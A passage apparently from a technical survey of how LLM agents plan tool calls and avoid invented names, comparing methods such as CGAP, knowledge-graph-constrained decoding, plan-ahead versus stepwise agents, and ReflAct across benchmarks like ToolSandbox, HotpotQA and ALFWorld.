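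4. A language model then works through the plan. It can run the next tool, add supporting calls, or stop and ask the user. To run a tool, it must cite a source for each argument, either a passage in the user's messages or a field in an earlier tool result. Software copies the value from that source and, where necessary, converts it with a fixed function.
5. After each forecast, a language model compares the call and its result with the request. The goal counts as complete only if this check succeeds. If a call fails or the check rejects it, the search runs again from the new state.

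The abstract plan has five calls, but the request needs seven. After the Paris forecast, there is still no source for the coordinates of Nice, so the model adds a second city lookup, and later a second date lookup. The software accepts such additions only if the rest of the plan still works. CGAP thus combines the methods described so far, planning the order of the calls in advance without naming anything and using feedback to fill in the particulars.

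Shrestha and colleagues compared CGAP with a plain agent that calls tools in a loop until it replies. In ToolSandbox conversations, the agent may have to change device settings, such as turning on cellular service before sending a message. ComplexFuncBench has travel requests, and the multi-turn part of BFCL has longer conversations with changing tools and missing details. The retail part of τ²-bench has customer-service tasks for an online shop. Each table cell gives the plain agent's score first, then CGAP's.

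| Test | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 → 81.2 | 58.6 → 83.1 | 72.4 → 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 → 58.0 | 53.2 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 66.0 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 34.0 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 62.0 | 56.5 → 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 → 61.4 | 33.3 → 44.7 | 64.9 → 73.7 |

CGAP did better every time, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences all exclude zero. But most of the improvement probably has little to do with invented names. Shrestha and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b with parts of the system removed one at a time. Without the rule that every value must have a source, scores fell by 3.6 to 5.4 points, though the drop on τ²-bench retail could have been due to chance. When a language model wrote the abstract plan in place of the search algorithm, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points. The largest drop was on ToolSandbox, where the planner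 also had handwritten rules about which settings a tool depends on. With GPT-5 mini, replacing the search made a clear difference only on ToolSandbox, where it lowered the score by 4.8 points, so stronger models seem to need less help ordering their calls.

The drop of 3.6 to 5.4 points in task success is the closest thing here to a measure of how much invented values hurt an agent that already reads its tool results. However, Shrestha and colleagues say task success does not capture the rule's main purpose, and nobody counted how many invented values reached a tool when the rule was off. The full system also used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent, although an agent that used a similar number to check its own work gained only 3.0 to 6.1 points.

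The rule works well for coordinates, dates and order numbers, which arrive in their own fields. It works less well in the office task, where the name P. Raman appears mid-sentence in a document. A citation in CGAP points to a whole field of a tool result, so copying the field would put the full text of the minutes into the contact search. The developer could add another language model as a tool for extracting names, but that model could guess, as the one that filled in Lisa Lopes did. The strict rule would also prevent the agent from composing the email, since the email's text is an argument too.

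### Limiting output to names that exist

Another approach lets the model write names, but only from a fixed list. Luo and colleagues did this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as "Niall Ferguson, child, Thomas Ferguson". Their software starts from the entity in the question and collects every chain of one or two links. It turns the chains into text and stores them in a prefix tree, which records what text can follow a given beginning.

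A language model normally chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. While this model writes a chain of facts, the software sets the probability of a possible next token to 0 unless some chain stored in the tree continues with that token. The model therefore can't write a name that is missing from the tree, or connect two real names by a link that is missing from the graph. It writes ten chains, each with a suggested answer. A larger general model then reads them and gives the final answer, with no restriction on which tokens it can choose.

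With GPT-4o-mini as the general model, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.2% of the questions in WebQSP, which are fairly simple, and 75.8% of those in the harder CWQ. Luo and colleagues also checked whether the chains behind the correct answers were in the graph. With the restriction, all of them were, as the method guarantees. Without it, the share of correct answers on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the chains behind those answers were in the graph.

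In one example, the unrestricted model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. It wrote that he was born in Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. Checking only the final answer would have missed the false birthplace. Some of the other chains may have been true, since knowledge graphs are incomplete, but the result suggests that answer scores can miss many unsupported names.

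Restricting the model to names on a list improves accuracy more when more of its wrong guesses are off the list. Suppose, in another invented example, that the model gives the right name a probability of 0.6. If names off the list get 0.3 and wrong names on the list get 0.1, removing the names off the list raises the probability of the right name to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If wrong names on the list get the whole remaining 0.4, the probability stays at 0.6. A list therefore helps most with identifiers and file names, where a random guess rarely matches anything real, and helps little with choosing between colleagues in an address book.

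Restricting the model to a list of names makes matters worse when the right name is missing, because the model can then only be wrong. In *NaviGATE*, Peng, Shan and colleagues (2026) use a prefix tree of all the entity names in a knowledge graph to fill in missing facts. They also give the model a shortlist of likely candidates, but warn that relying on it too much can force a wrong choice when the right entity is not on it. They therefore train the model to fall back on its own knowledge when that happens. Without some fallback, a restriction can replace an invented name, which a lookup would probably reject, with a real but wrong one that every lookup accepts.

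### Copying the wrong value

None of these designs ensures that a real value is the one the user meant. In CGAP, the model could cite the latitude of Paris when requesting a forecast for Nice. The call would still run because the source is genuine and the number has the right format. The check meant to catch the mistake comes after the call, which is harmless for a forecast but too late to stop an email or a refund. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have not measured how often it happens. They also do not restrict the agent's final reply to the user, so it could still contain an invented name.

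Restricting the output to a knowledge graph has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues note that a chain can be present in the graph and still not answer the question. A stored value can also become wrong before the agent uses it. In one of their examples, an agent has to notify a facility's operator, but the operator has changed and the saved plan still names the previous one. If a placeholder had been filled before the change, the message would go to the previous operator, even though the name came from a valid source.

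## Comparisons on database and encyclopedia questions

If placeholders remove the need to guess names, an agent that plans ahead with them should do about as well as one that reads every tool result. Otani and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 3,000 questions and found nearly equal accuracy in most settings, with planning ahead usually giving the model far less text to process. They scored answers without checking names, but one of their tests is more relevant to hallucinated entities because it stopped the tools from correcting names the model had made up.

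### What changed and what stayed the same

Comparisons of planning methods often change several things at once. In *ReHoPER* (2026), for example, the versions without replanning or without look-ahead also choose questions differently and stop at different points, so the researchers say their results do not isolate a single mechanism. Otani and colleagues kept almost everything fixed, giving both of their agents the same tools, the same ten worked examples for each question and nearly the same prompt. One prompt asked for "the entire plan" and the other for "one action at a time".

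The agent that wrote its entire plan in advance replanned after a failure. An empty result counted as a failure, but the agent could keep the steps it had already planned if that result made sense for the question. Both agents could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures. The comparison did not include an agent that planned ahead and never replanned. Otani and colleagues suspect that planning ahead looked fragile in earlier studies because those agents could not recover from errors.

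The questions came from five datasets:

- KQA Pro supplied 929 questions about part of Wikidata, a public database of facts. The agents had 27 tools for looking things up, filtering, following links and counting.
- GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ together supplied 1,115 questions about Freebase, an older database of the same type, with seven tools.
- HotpotQA supplied 1,000 tasks, each made up of one to five questions. One tool searched Wikipedia and returned a short answer, and another made simple comparisons.

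A GrailQA question asks which movie with a television running time under 60 minutes features Taylor Lautner. A plan might find Lautner in the database, follow a link to his films, find everything shorter than 60 minutes and keep the films on both lists. The planner can take Lautner's name from the question, but it also has to supply the database's names for the links, which the question may not contain.

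The four models were GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. Otani and colleagues classed the last two as reasoning models with stronger planning abilities. They ran every combination three times and had a language model judge the answers.

### Accuracy

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with replanning on failure first and stepwise planning second.

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
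|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| HotpotQA, one to five questions | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

In 17 of the 20 pairs, the two scores differed by no more than 4 points. Two of the exceptions were Gemini-3-Flash on GrailQA and GraphQ, where stepwise planning scored 15.4 and 17.2 points lower. The third was Qwen3-235B on HotpotQA, where stepwise planning scored 9.8 points higher. Stepwise planning was 1.6 points worse on average across all 20 pairs, but 0.6 points better when Gemini-3-Flash was excluded.

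In Otani and colleagues' regression, stepwise planning has a significant advantage on HotpotQA for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B. Their conclusion that there is no statistical evidence of an advantage is therefore too strong for HotpotQA, though it is fair as a summary of the whole table. HotpotQA is also where their agents searched ordinary text, and where Yin and colleagues found their largest gain from feedback, 6.7 points. Qwen3's advance plans were considerably worse, so its transcripts would be a good place to look for invented names, but the study did not break those errors down by type.

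### Longer and wider plans

If planning ahead forced a guess at every link in a chain of calls, its disadvantage should grow with the length of the chain. This can be checked because Otani and colleagues worked out a correct plan for each question and measured its depth and breadth. Depth, d, is the number of calls in the longest chain in which each call needs the previous call's result. Breadth, b, is the total number of calls divided by the depth.

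One example question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The plan is to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare it with Google. The last three calls form a chain, so the depth is 3 and the breadth is 4/3.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the probability p of a correct answer to these measures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂b + β₃s + β₄ds + β₅bs + controls

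Here s is 1 for stepwise planning and 0 for replanning on failure, and the controls account for differences such as question type. A positive β₄ would mean that stepwise planning does relatively better as chains get longer. Otani and colleagues estimated β₄ for each of the four models on KQA Pro, on the three Freebase datasets together and on HotpotQA. It was significantly positive in none of the 12 cases and significantly negative in two. For breadth, β₅ was significantly positive once and significantly negative four times.

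Deeper questions were harder for both agents, with every model and in every group of questions, but the pattern did not match what forced guessing would produce. The planners probably did not have to guess, because both prompts told the model to write `$i` for the output of step i. A plan could therefore refer to the parent company of Instagram, for example, without naming it.

### When the tools stop correcting names

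A database tool needs the exact name of a link or property. If the database has `employee_counts` and the planner uses `employees`, a strict tool finds nothing. In the main experiment, the tools repaired such mistakes through soft matching. They searched for the ten most similar names in the database, and GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether one of them fitted. If none did, the agent received the ten names as a hint.

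Soft matching hides many invented names, because a call with a made-up relation name can run as if the name were correct. Otani and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without soft matching. The tools no longer corrected names themselves, although on KQA Pro they still returned the single closest name.

On KQA Pro and WebQSP, this made almost no difference, and neither agent lost more than 1.4 points with any model. The changes were larger on the other two datasets. The table gives the changes in percentage points, again with replanning on failure first.

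| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | −1.1 / −1.5 | −3.5 / −1.9 | −7.3 / −6.1 | −3.9 / −10.2 |
| GraphQ | −6.2 / −5.6 | −4.8 / −6.2 | −9.8 / −8.2 | −7.8 / −17.8 |

With the first three models, the two agents lost similar amounts, each between 2.5 and 3 points on average over all four database datasets. Gemini-3-Flash lost far more when it planned stepwise.

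Two things may explain why reading every result didn't help. First, a made-up relation name causes the call to fail, and the other planner runs again after a failed call. Second, the earlier results probably don't contain the correct name. For example, a successful lookup of Google returns an entry for Google, which may not show the database's relation name for number of employees. The stepwise agent then has to guess the name just as the other agent does, and both detect a wrong guess from the error.

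The test covers only invented names of relations, properties and categories, since the people and things in a database question are usually named in the question itself. The ten worked examples may also have reduced guessing, because Otani and colleagues chose examples similar to each question, and similar questions often use the same relations. A change in accuracy also does not measure how many names the agent invented, because it leaves out names the agent corrected after an error and includes questions the agent failed for other reasons after the tools became stricter.

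The equivalent test on HotpotQA limited each search to one retrieved passage instead of ten. GPT-4.1-mini lost about 10 points with both replanning on failure and stepwise planning. Stepwise planning was less affected by this limit than replanning on failure in GPT-5-mini, but much more affected in Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5-mini lost 6.7 points with replanning on failure and gained 1.4 with stepwise planning, while Gemini-3-Flash lost 6.5 points with replanning on failure and 19.0 with stepwise planning.

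### Agents that repeat a failed call

Because Gemini-3-Flash did poorly with stepwise planning, Otani and colleagues counted how often an agent made exactly the same call twice. Gemini-3-Flash did this in 45.5% of HotpotQA tasks with stepwise planning, compared with 5.9% with replanning on failure. The figures were 35.8% and 0.0% on GraphQ, and 29.3% and 1.9% on GrailQA. When each search returned only one passage, the HotpotQA figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%.

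In one published example, part of the task was to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and film producer. The search returned a passage about Richard Schlesinger, and the tool detected the mismatch, reported an error and suggested a different question or tool. The stepwise agent searched for John Schlesinger's occupations with and without the word "director", then repeated both searches. After the same first error, the replanning agent reworded the question, moved on to the other director in the task, Barbara Albert, and then returned to Schlesinger with a search for "the English film director John Schlesinger".

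Otani and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. An agent that replans only after a failure has fewer chances to retry without thinking ahead, and it must write a complete route to the answer, which may lead it to change its approach. Some of the difference may also come from the wording of the prompts and not from when the agent plans, and this is the one clear gap in the comparison's controls. The message requesting a new plan includes the instruction "Do not repeat, modify, or reissue any executed step", and the stepwise prompt has no such line.

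The rate of repeated calls also varies greatly between models. GPT-5-mini repeated a call in 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks when it planned stepwise, but in 6.3% when it replanned on failure. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B repeated calls in fewer than 3% of tasks on every dataset, and Qwen3-235B repeated them slightly more often when it planned ahead. Repeated calls do not always lower scores much, since GPT-5-mini's stepwise score on HotpotQA was only 1.2 points lower. They may explain much of Gemini-3-Flash's loss on GrailQA and GraphQ, but the model repeated calls even more often on HotpotQA and lost only 2.6 points there.

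Giving a stuck agent more steps may not help much. *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (2025) compared a ReAct agent running on gpt-oss-20b with a system that has a separate planner. The researchers then raised the ReAct agent's limit from 20 steps to 100 on the questions where it had run out of steps but the planner system had succeeded. Performance rose by an average of only 4.8%. In the remaining cases, the agent followed a wrong path, gave a wrong answer or reached the new limit.

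These loops are a drawback of feedback, but they have little to do with invented names. The agent named the right person in every Schlesinger search. It read an accurate error message after each attempt and still failed to use it, which fits Gumaan's finding that a failed call in the transcript can make a model more likely to repeat it.

### Token costs

Stepwise planning used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens as replanning on failure, with a median of 2.5. In the experiment by Otani and colleagues, the model reread the descriptions of all the tools at every step. The difference was therefore largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools. There, GPT-5-mini read 97,239 tokens per question with stepwise planning and 21,144 with replanning on failure. On HotpotQA, which has two tools, it read 51,442 and 29,062.

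The results for output tokens are less consistent. GPT-5-mini wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as many when it planned stepwise as when it planned ahead. *As Expected?* (2026) points out that a stepwise agent starts a new round of reasoning for each action, which probably explains the difference. Otani and colleagues report that planning ahead also reduced output for Gemini-3-Flash, but their table shows that this model wrote fewer output tokens stepwise on every dataset, as did GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B. Input made up most of the total in every case, so planning ahead still used fewer tokens overall.

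The input token counts also roughly indicate how often the replanning agent had to be called again. GraphQ and WebQSP use the same seven tools, so their first prompts should be similar in length. Yet the replanning agent read 2.3 to 3.4 times as many tokens per question on GraphQ, depending on the model, so many of its GraphQ plans must have failed at least once. On those questions, the agent read results fairly often, which makes it less surprising that it matched an agent that read them all.

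Writing the plan takes few tokens. *Plan Before Search* (2026) trained search agents to list all their sub-questions before the first search. The plans took up 2.96% of the tokens in the training runs, while the retrieved documents took up 76.1%. Otani and colleagues' search tool returned a short answer instead of whole documents, which kept the record small. Rereading a record of full documents at every step would probably take more compute.

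### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle the question

The agents were nearly equally accurate, but they may have made different kinds of errors. One could have invented more names while the other got stuck more often. Several features of the experiment also made invented names less likely, or easier to detect, than they would be in the office task.

Placeholders matter most. A model could still write a guessed name instead, as the Lumos planner did with "Madonna", but the instructions and worked examples encouraged it to use placeholders.

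The choice of questions also helped the placeholders work better. Otani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to remove HotpotQA questions in which an intermediate step could have several answers, such as "Which star of A was also in B?", so each remaining step had one answer to pass on. Several answers caused no difficulty on the database questions, because the database tools can take a whole list of results and filter it. A plan that must pick one person from a list, or react to an unexpected result, would be a harder test.

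Replanning also depends on a tool call failing, and a name that is real but wrong seldom makes a call fail. In the Schlesinger example, the search tool was unusual because it contained a language model that compared the passage with the question, so it returned an error when the passage was about the wrong person. An ordinary address book would not return an error for the wrong person.

Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions about stable data, and expect stepwise planning to remain useful when an agent has to explore. Their results are good evidence that an agent with placeholders and clear error messages doesn't need to read every result to answer such questions. They don't measure what happens when a plan has to contain a name, which would require a version without placeholders and a check of every name in the calls.

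### An earlier comparison without tools

Otani and colleagues built on *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o-mini to compare ways of dividing up a task. Its agents had no external tools. For HotpotQA, the prompt contained the text needed to answer the question, so the agents only had to read it and combine the facts.

The table shows three of their methods. In the stepwise version, the model wrote one subtask and its result before choosing the next. In the two plan-first versions, it wrote all the subtasks, either as a single list or as a graph showing which subtasks depended on which, and then carried them out. The HotpotQA score measures overlap with the correct answer, the HumanEval score is the percentage of programs that pass their tests, and the MATH score is the percentage of competition problems solved.

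| Test | Stepwise | Plan first, as a list | Plan first, as a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| MATH | 44.7 | 52.1 | 48.0 |
| HumanEval | 89.9 | 82.5 | 84.3 |

Stepwise planning did worst on HotpotQA, 7 points below simply asking for the answer, and best on HumanEval. Liu and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from repeated refinement, while comprehension questions suit plans with parallel parts. The differences are larger than most of those in the later study, but they don't measure the effect of tool results, because the model had no tools and each "result" was more text from the same model. Such text can help the model organise its reading of the supplied passages, but it can't introduce a name that was in neither the passages nor the model's memory.

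The study shows that a plan can avoid naming its intermediate results without special notation such as #1. One example asks for the new acronym of VIVA Media AG, which changed its name in 2004. The model's first step is to identify the company's new name, and the second begins "Determine if the new name has a specific acronym". A general-purpose model wrote this plan, which supports the suspicion that the Lumos planner's guess came partly from its training.

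Unlike in the tool experiment, the stepwise version used the fewest tokens on HotpotQA, at 5,181 per question, compared with 6,600 for the graph and 8,255 for the list. Liu and colleagues called the model separately for each planned subtask and included the original question and its passages every time. Planning ahead saves tokens only if software can carry out the steps without calling the large model again.

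### Whether agents follow the plans they write

A comparison of planning methods assumes that an agent that planned ahead then followed its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B). Each model wrote a plan, which then went into the prompt of an ordinary stepwise agent running on the same model. A program compared the agent's actions with the plan and counted the plan as followed if every step that could be matched to an action appeared in the right order, even with extra actions in between.

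Most agents did not keep to their plans. Agents did so in 22–27% of runs on simulated household tasks, 28–45% on Mind2Web (a set of website tasks), and 12–25% on software repairs, but in 42–68% on WebArena (another set of web tasks). They kept to longer plans less often, following 37–50% of household plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. Even when the model had explicitly chosen a fixed plan that it was not supposed to change, agents kept to fewer than a third of these plans on Mind2Web and the software repairs.

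These percentages are approximate because it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step. Two people who judged the same 100 household runs agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

The runs in the experiment by Otani and colleagues don't have this problem, because software ran the planned calls exactly as written until one failed. The problem matters more for agents that write a to-do list and then work stepwise. Such an agent may seem to have planned ahead, but it reads every result and can change any later step. If its list says to email Anna Becker and the minutes then name Priya Raman, the agent can still write to the right person. Oota and colleagues' program would record a broken plan, even though the feedback had worked. For the same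 reason, counting unsupported names in written plans would overstate how many reach a tool.

Putting a plan in the prompt also had little effect on success. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, the stepwise agent completed 44% of the household tasks without a plan and 48% with one. Software that enforced a planning method did much better, reaching 92% with the best method. That method carried out about three complete plans per task and picked the most promising run. When the plain stepwise agent was given three attempts and the same way of choosing between them, it reached only 53%.

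Oota and colleagues also compared two enforced methods that differ mainly in their use of feedback. One followed a fixed plan to the end and used its observations only to carry out the current step, such as finding which of several countertops held the mug. The other could revise the rest of its plan after each step. On the web and software tasks, revising the plan gave a higher success rate in four of the nine combinations of model and test, and a lower rate in five. On the household tasks, where the agent may have to search for an object before using it, revising the plan gave a higher success rate with all three models, by 4 to 11 points.

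## Comparisons in simulated worlds the agent must explore

In a simulated home, unlike a database, an agent can't see what is in a cupboard until it opens it. Placeholders don't help the planner decide where to look, so a full plan to the goal has to assume where each object is, and there is rarely one obvious assumption. *MemPlan* (2026), which describes a planning system for text games, notes that a missing object, location or condition can have many plausible completions.

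In these games, the software describes a room in words, the agent types a command such as `open cabinet 2`, and the software replies with what happened, or with an error or "Nothing happens" if it rejects the command. The best known is ALFWorld, which has household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin.

### Planning only as far as the known facts

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning when facts are missing. A conservative agent relies only on the task description and what it has observed. If that isn't enough to plan all the way to the goal, it plans as far as an intermediate point, such as an unexplored room, and extends the plan when it gets there. An aggressive agent fills in every missing fact with an assumption, plans all the way to the goal and replans only when the game rejects an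 action. Aggressive planning is therefore replanning on failure, while conservative planning is close to stepwise planning, except that the agent can plan several actions at a time.

The first of their two games, Coin Collector, has nine numbered rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which one holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. In some runs, the aggressive agent also received ten statistics about the layouts, for instance that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. These statistics take the place of common sense, which doesn't help with numbered rooms.

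The second game is a simplified ALFWorld with five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture or containers and 15 objects. A typical task is to put a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet. The prompt names every room, container and object, with an instruction not to invent others. It leaves out where things are and how the rooms connect, so an aggressive agent has to guess from common sense.

Each game had 100 problems. The table gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, then the average number of calls to the model. An attempt fails when the game rejects an action.

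| Game | Model | Conservative | Aggressive | Aggressive with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 / 4.23 | 3.10 / 4.09 | 1.47 / 2.47 |
| Coin Collector | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 / 4.43 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 1.51 / 2.51 |
| Coin Collector | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 / 4.45 | 2.61 / 3.61 | 1.62 / 2.62 |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-Flash | 1.33 / 5.69 | 2.83 / 3.81 | not tested |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.14 / 5.89 | 2.67 / 3.67 | not tested |

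Every agent in the table solved 98% to 100% of its problems, but the agents differed in how many failed attempts and model calls they made. The conservative agents made far fewer failed attempts in both games. In Coin Collector, the aggressive agents used about 40% fewer model calls when they had statistics, but the reduction was much smaller when they had to guess blindly. In ALFWorld, they used about a third fewer calls.

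Guessing also led to more failures when the coin was farther away. When the coin was two moves away, the aggressive agents without statistics failed 1.93 times on average. At five or six moves, they failed 4.24 times, while the conservative agents stayed below 0.1. Only 15 of the Coin Collector problems were that long, though. Otani and colleagues found no such pattern on database questions, where placeholders let the planner avoid most guesses.

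### What the agents assumed

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that describe the world in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and use an ordinary planning program to work out the actions. Each connection between rooms that the model assumes appears in a file, so these assumptions are easy to count. In Coin Collector without statistics, the aggressive version failed because of an assumed connection 2.11 times per problem with DeepSeek-Flash, 2.38 times with Gemini-3-Flash and 1.67 times with Qwen3.8-27B. These made up more than half of its failures with each model. The conservative version had no such failures.

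This is unusually direct evidence that planning only from known facts prevents unsupported guesses. However, the guesses were about connections between real rooms whose names the prompt had given. They are more like assuming that Anna Becker is the person who promised the figures than like inventing `budget_minutes.docx`.

The instructions probably explain part of the difference. The conservative prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT assume any information", while the aggressive one tells the model to infer what is missing. Another version used nearly the same prompt as the conservative agent but allowed the model to infer missing facts. Without statistics, this change raised failed attempts in Coin Collector from 0.03 to 1.08 with DeepSeek-Flash, from 0.09 to 2.16 with Gemini-3-Flash and from 0.00 to 1.18 with Qwen3.8-27B. The opportunity to get feedback was not enough, because the models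 often guessed when they could have stopped to look.

The game did not always reject a wrong guess at once. A move command names both a room and a direction, but the game follows only the direction. An agent that asks to go west to room 9 may therefore arrive in room 3 without an error. This happened in 809 of the aggressive agents' 3,953 planning rounds. In 805 of these, the game rejected a later action in the same plan, which exposed the mistake. In the office task, no later action can expose the mistake, because the email to the wrong person is the last step.

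The model sometimes relied on the statistics over what the agent had seen. When Gemini-3-Flash wrote the PDDL, failures that contradicted a known connection rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem once the aggressive agent received statistics. The model sometimes put back a likely connection that it had already observed to be absent. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems, so the statistics were accurate on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm misleading ones would do.

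Conservative planning had no clear advantage when the models had to describe ALFWorld in PDDL. DeepSeek-Flash solved 63% of problems with conservative planning and 75% with aggressive planning, while Qwen3.8-27B solved 30% and 26%. The conservative versions also made more failed attempts and about two to three times as many model calls. The models had trouble with PDDL, and more rounds of feedback meant they had to write more files correctly.

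Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where good background knowledge is available and mistakes are easy to undo, and conservative planning where they are not, as in a laboratory procedure. They have not tested this advice outside the two games.

### Losing track of the world despite feedback

An agent can read every result and still act on a wrong description of the world. When DeepSeek-Flash wrote conservative PDDL descriptions for Coin Collector, 1.52 of its 1.59 failures per problem came from putting the agent in the wrong room. The record contained the correct room each time, but the model typically copied the starting room into the new file instead of updating it.

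Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, studied this problem by changing what an agent writes before it acts. They compared four prompts:

- The first asks for an action with no written reasoning.
- ReAct asks for a thought about the current situation and what to do next, then an action.
- The third asks for a plan at the first step and only actions after that.
- ReflAct, their own prompt, asks the agent before each action to describe its state in relation to the goal, including where it is and what it is holding.

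The table shows the percentage of 134 ALFWorld tasks that each agent completed.

| Model | No reasoning | ReAct | Plan at first step | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |

All four agents saw the result of every action before choosing the next. The agent with a first-step plan was therefore not planning ahead in the sense used here, so its near tie with ReAct (a difference of one task with GPT-4o) is not evidence about planning without feedback. The table shows how much agents can differ in their use of the same feedback.

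One of ReAct's failures came from ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, where the task was to boil lead. The agent found a paper cup of lead on a workshop table. In its next thought, it correctly described the cup as on the table but continued "Now that I have lead", then left for the foundry without picking up the cup. The agent had confused seeing the lead with holding it. This was not a hallucinated entity, because the lead was real and the agent had the right name for it.

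In one ALFWorld failure, the agent needed a bar of soap. It had looked in cabinet 1, taken out a soap bottle and put it back. It then tried to return to cabinet 1 for the soap bar, even though the record already showed that the bar wasn't there, and got stuck in a loop.

Kim and colleagues suspected that the written thoughts were part of the problem, because a model may follow its latest thought more closely than the observations before it. They measured the entropy of the model's choice of next action:

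H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when the model is certain to choose one action and rises as it spreads its probability over more of them. Over the 134 ALFWorld tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's entropy averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, this is like choosing evenly among 3.4 actions without thoughts and 1.3 with them.

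A correct thought should make the model more certain, so lower entropy alone doesn't show that thoughts override observations. In a smaller but more direct test, Kim and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had opened a microwave to heat an apple, and inserted different thoughts while leaving the record unchanged. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while two thoughts with wrong or conflicting information made unsuitable actions more likely. The test covered only one moment in one task with a small model, but it shows how a wrong name in a thought could reach the next call even when a tool result contains the right one.

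*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues more strongly that agents working from a growing text log lack a proper summary of what their history implies about the world, and that more reasoning over the raw text can't replace it. ReflAct's results suggest that a written summary can help, at least in ALFWorld, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, reran the same prompts in their own software. With GPT-4o, ReflAct beat ReAct by 9.0 points, close to the original 8.2, but with Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage fell from 31.4 points to 5.9.

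### Why rejected actions are a poor measure of invented names

Kim and colleagues also report that ReflAct had a lower rate of hallucinated actions than ReAct. They define this rate as the share of actions that lead to an error message such as "Nothing happens". Such actions would include commands to use an object that doesn't exist, but also many other mistakes.

In one example, an agent holding a lettuce tries to cool it with the fridge while standing at the countertop. The game returns "Nothing happens", so the action counts as hallucinated, even though the lettuce and the fridge both exist and are the right objects to use. Going to the wrong cupboard produces no error, so it doesn't count.

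Jung and Jung measured nearly the same thing in ScienceWorld and called it the invalid-action rate. They found that commands the game couldn't parse contributed most to it. In one run, the agent had to make violet paint, found the right paints, and then wrote nine badly worded commands in a row, all of which counted as invalid. Their rerun also found almost no difference between ReAct and ReflAct in ScienceWorld, with rates across three models of 39.0% and 38.8% under Kim and colleagues' definition.

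The rate of rejected actions shows that errors can build up despite feedback. With Llama-3.1-8B, the game rejected 14.5% of ReflAct's actions in the first third of an episode, 44.1% in the second and 71.4% in the last. Failed episodes run longer and contain more errors, but the rate also rose within successful ones, from 2.6% to 37.0%. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, 22% to 32% of invalid actions repeated a command the game had already rejected. This fits Gumaan's results for much smaller models.

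An agent with a lower rate of rejected actions doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. With GPT-4o in ScienceWorld, the agent that wrote no reasoning had the lowest rate, 20.9%, but completed 53.6% of tasks. The best agent completed 64.0% and had 27.7% of its actions rejected.

### Fixed subgoals and subgoals set one at a time

The best agent was Jung and Jung's own SGG-ReflAct. Before the first action, a language model writes four subgoals, which stay fixed for the whole episode. At each step, the agent names its current subgoal, describes its progress and then acts. The model makes few guesses when writing the subgoals because they are general. For boiling mercury, the first is "Find and obtain mercury", which doesn't mention where the mercury might be.

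The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with ReflAct first and SGG-ReflAct second.

| Game | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 89.6 / 90.3 | 62.7 / 72.4 | 35.8 / 50.7 |
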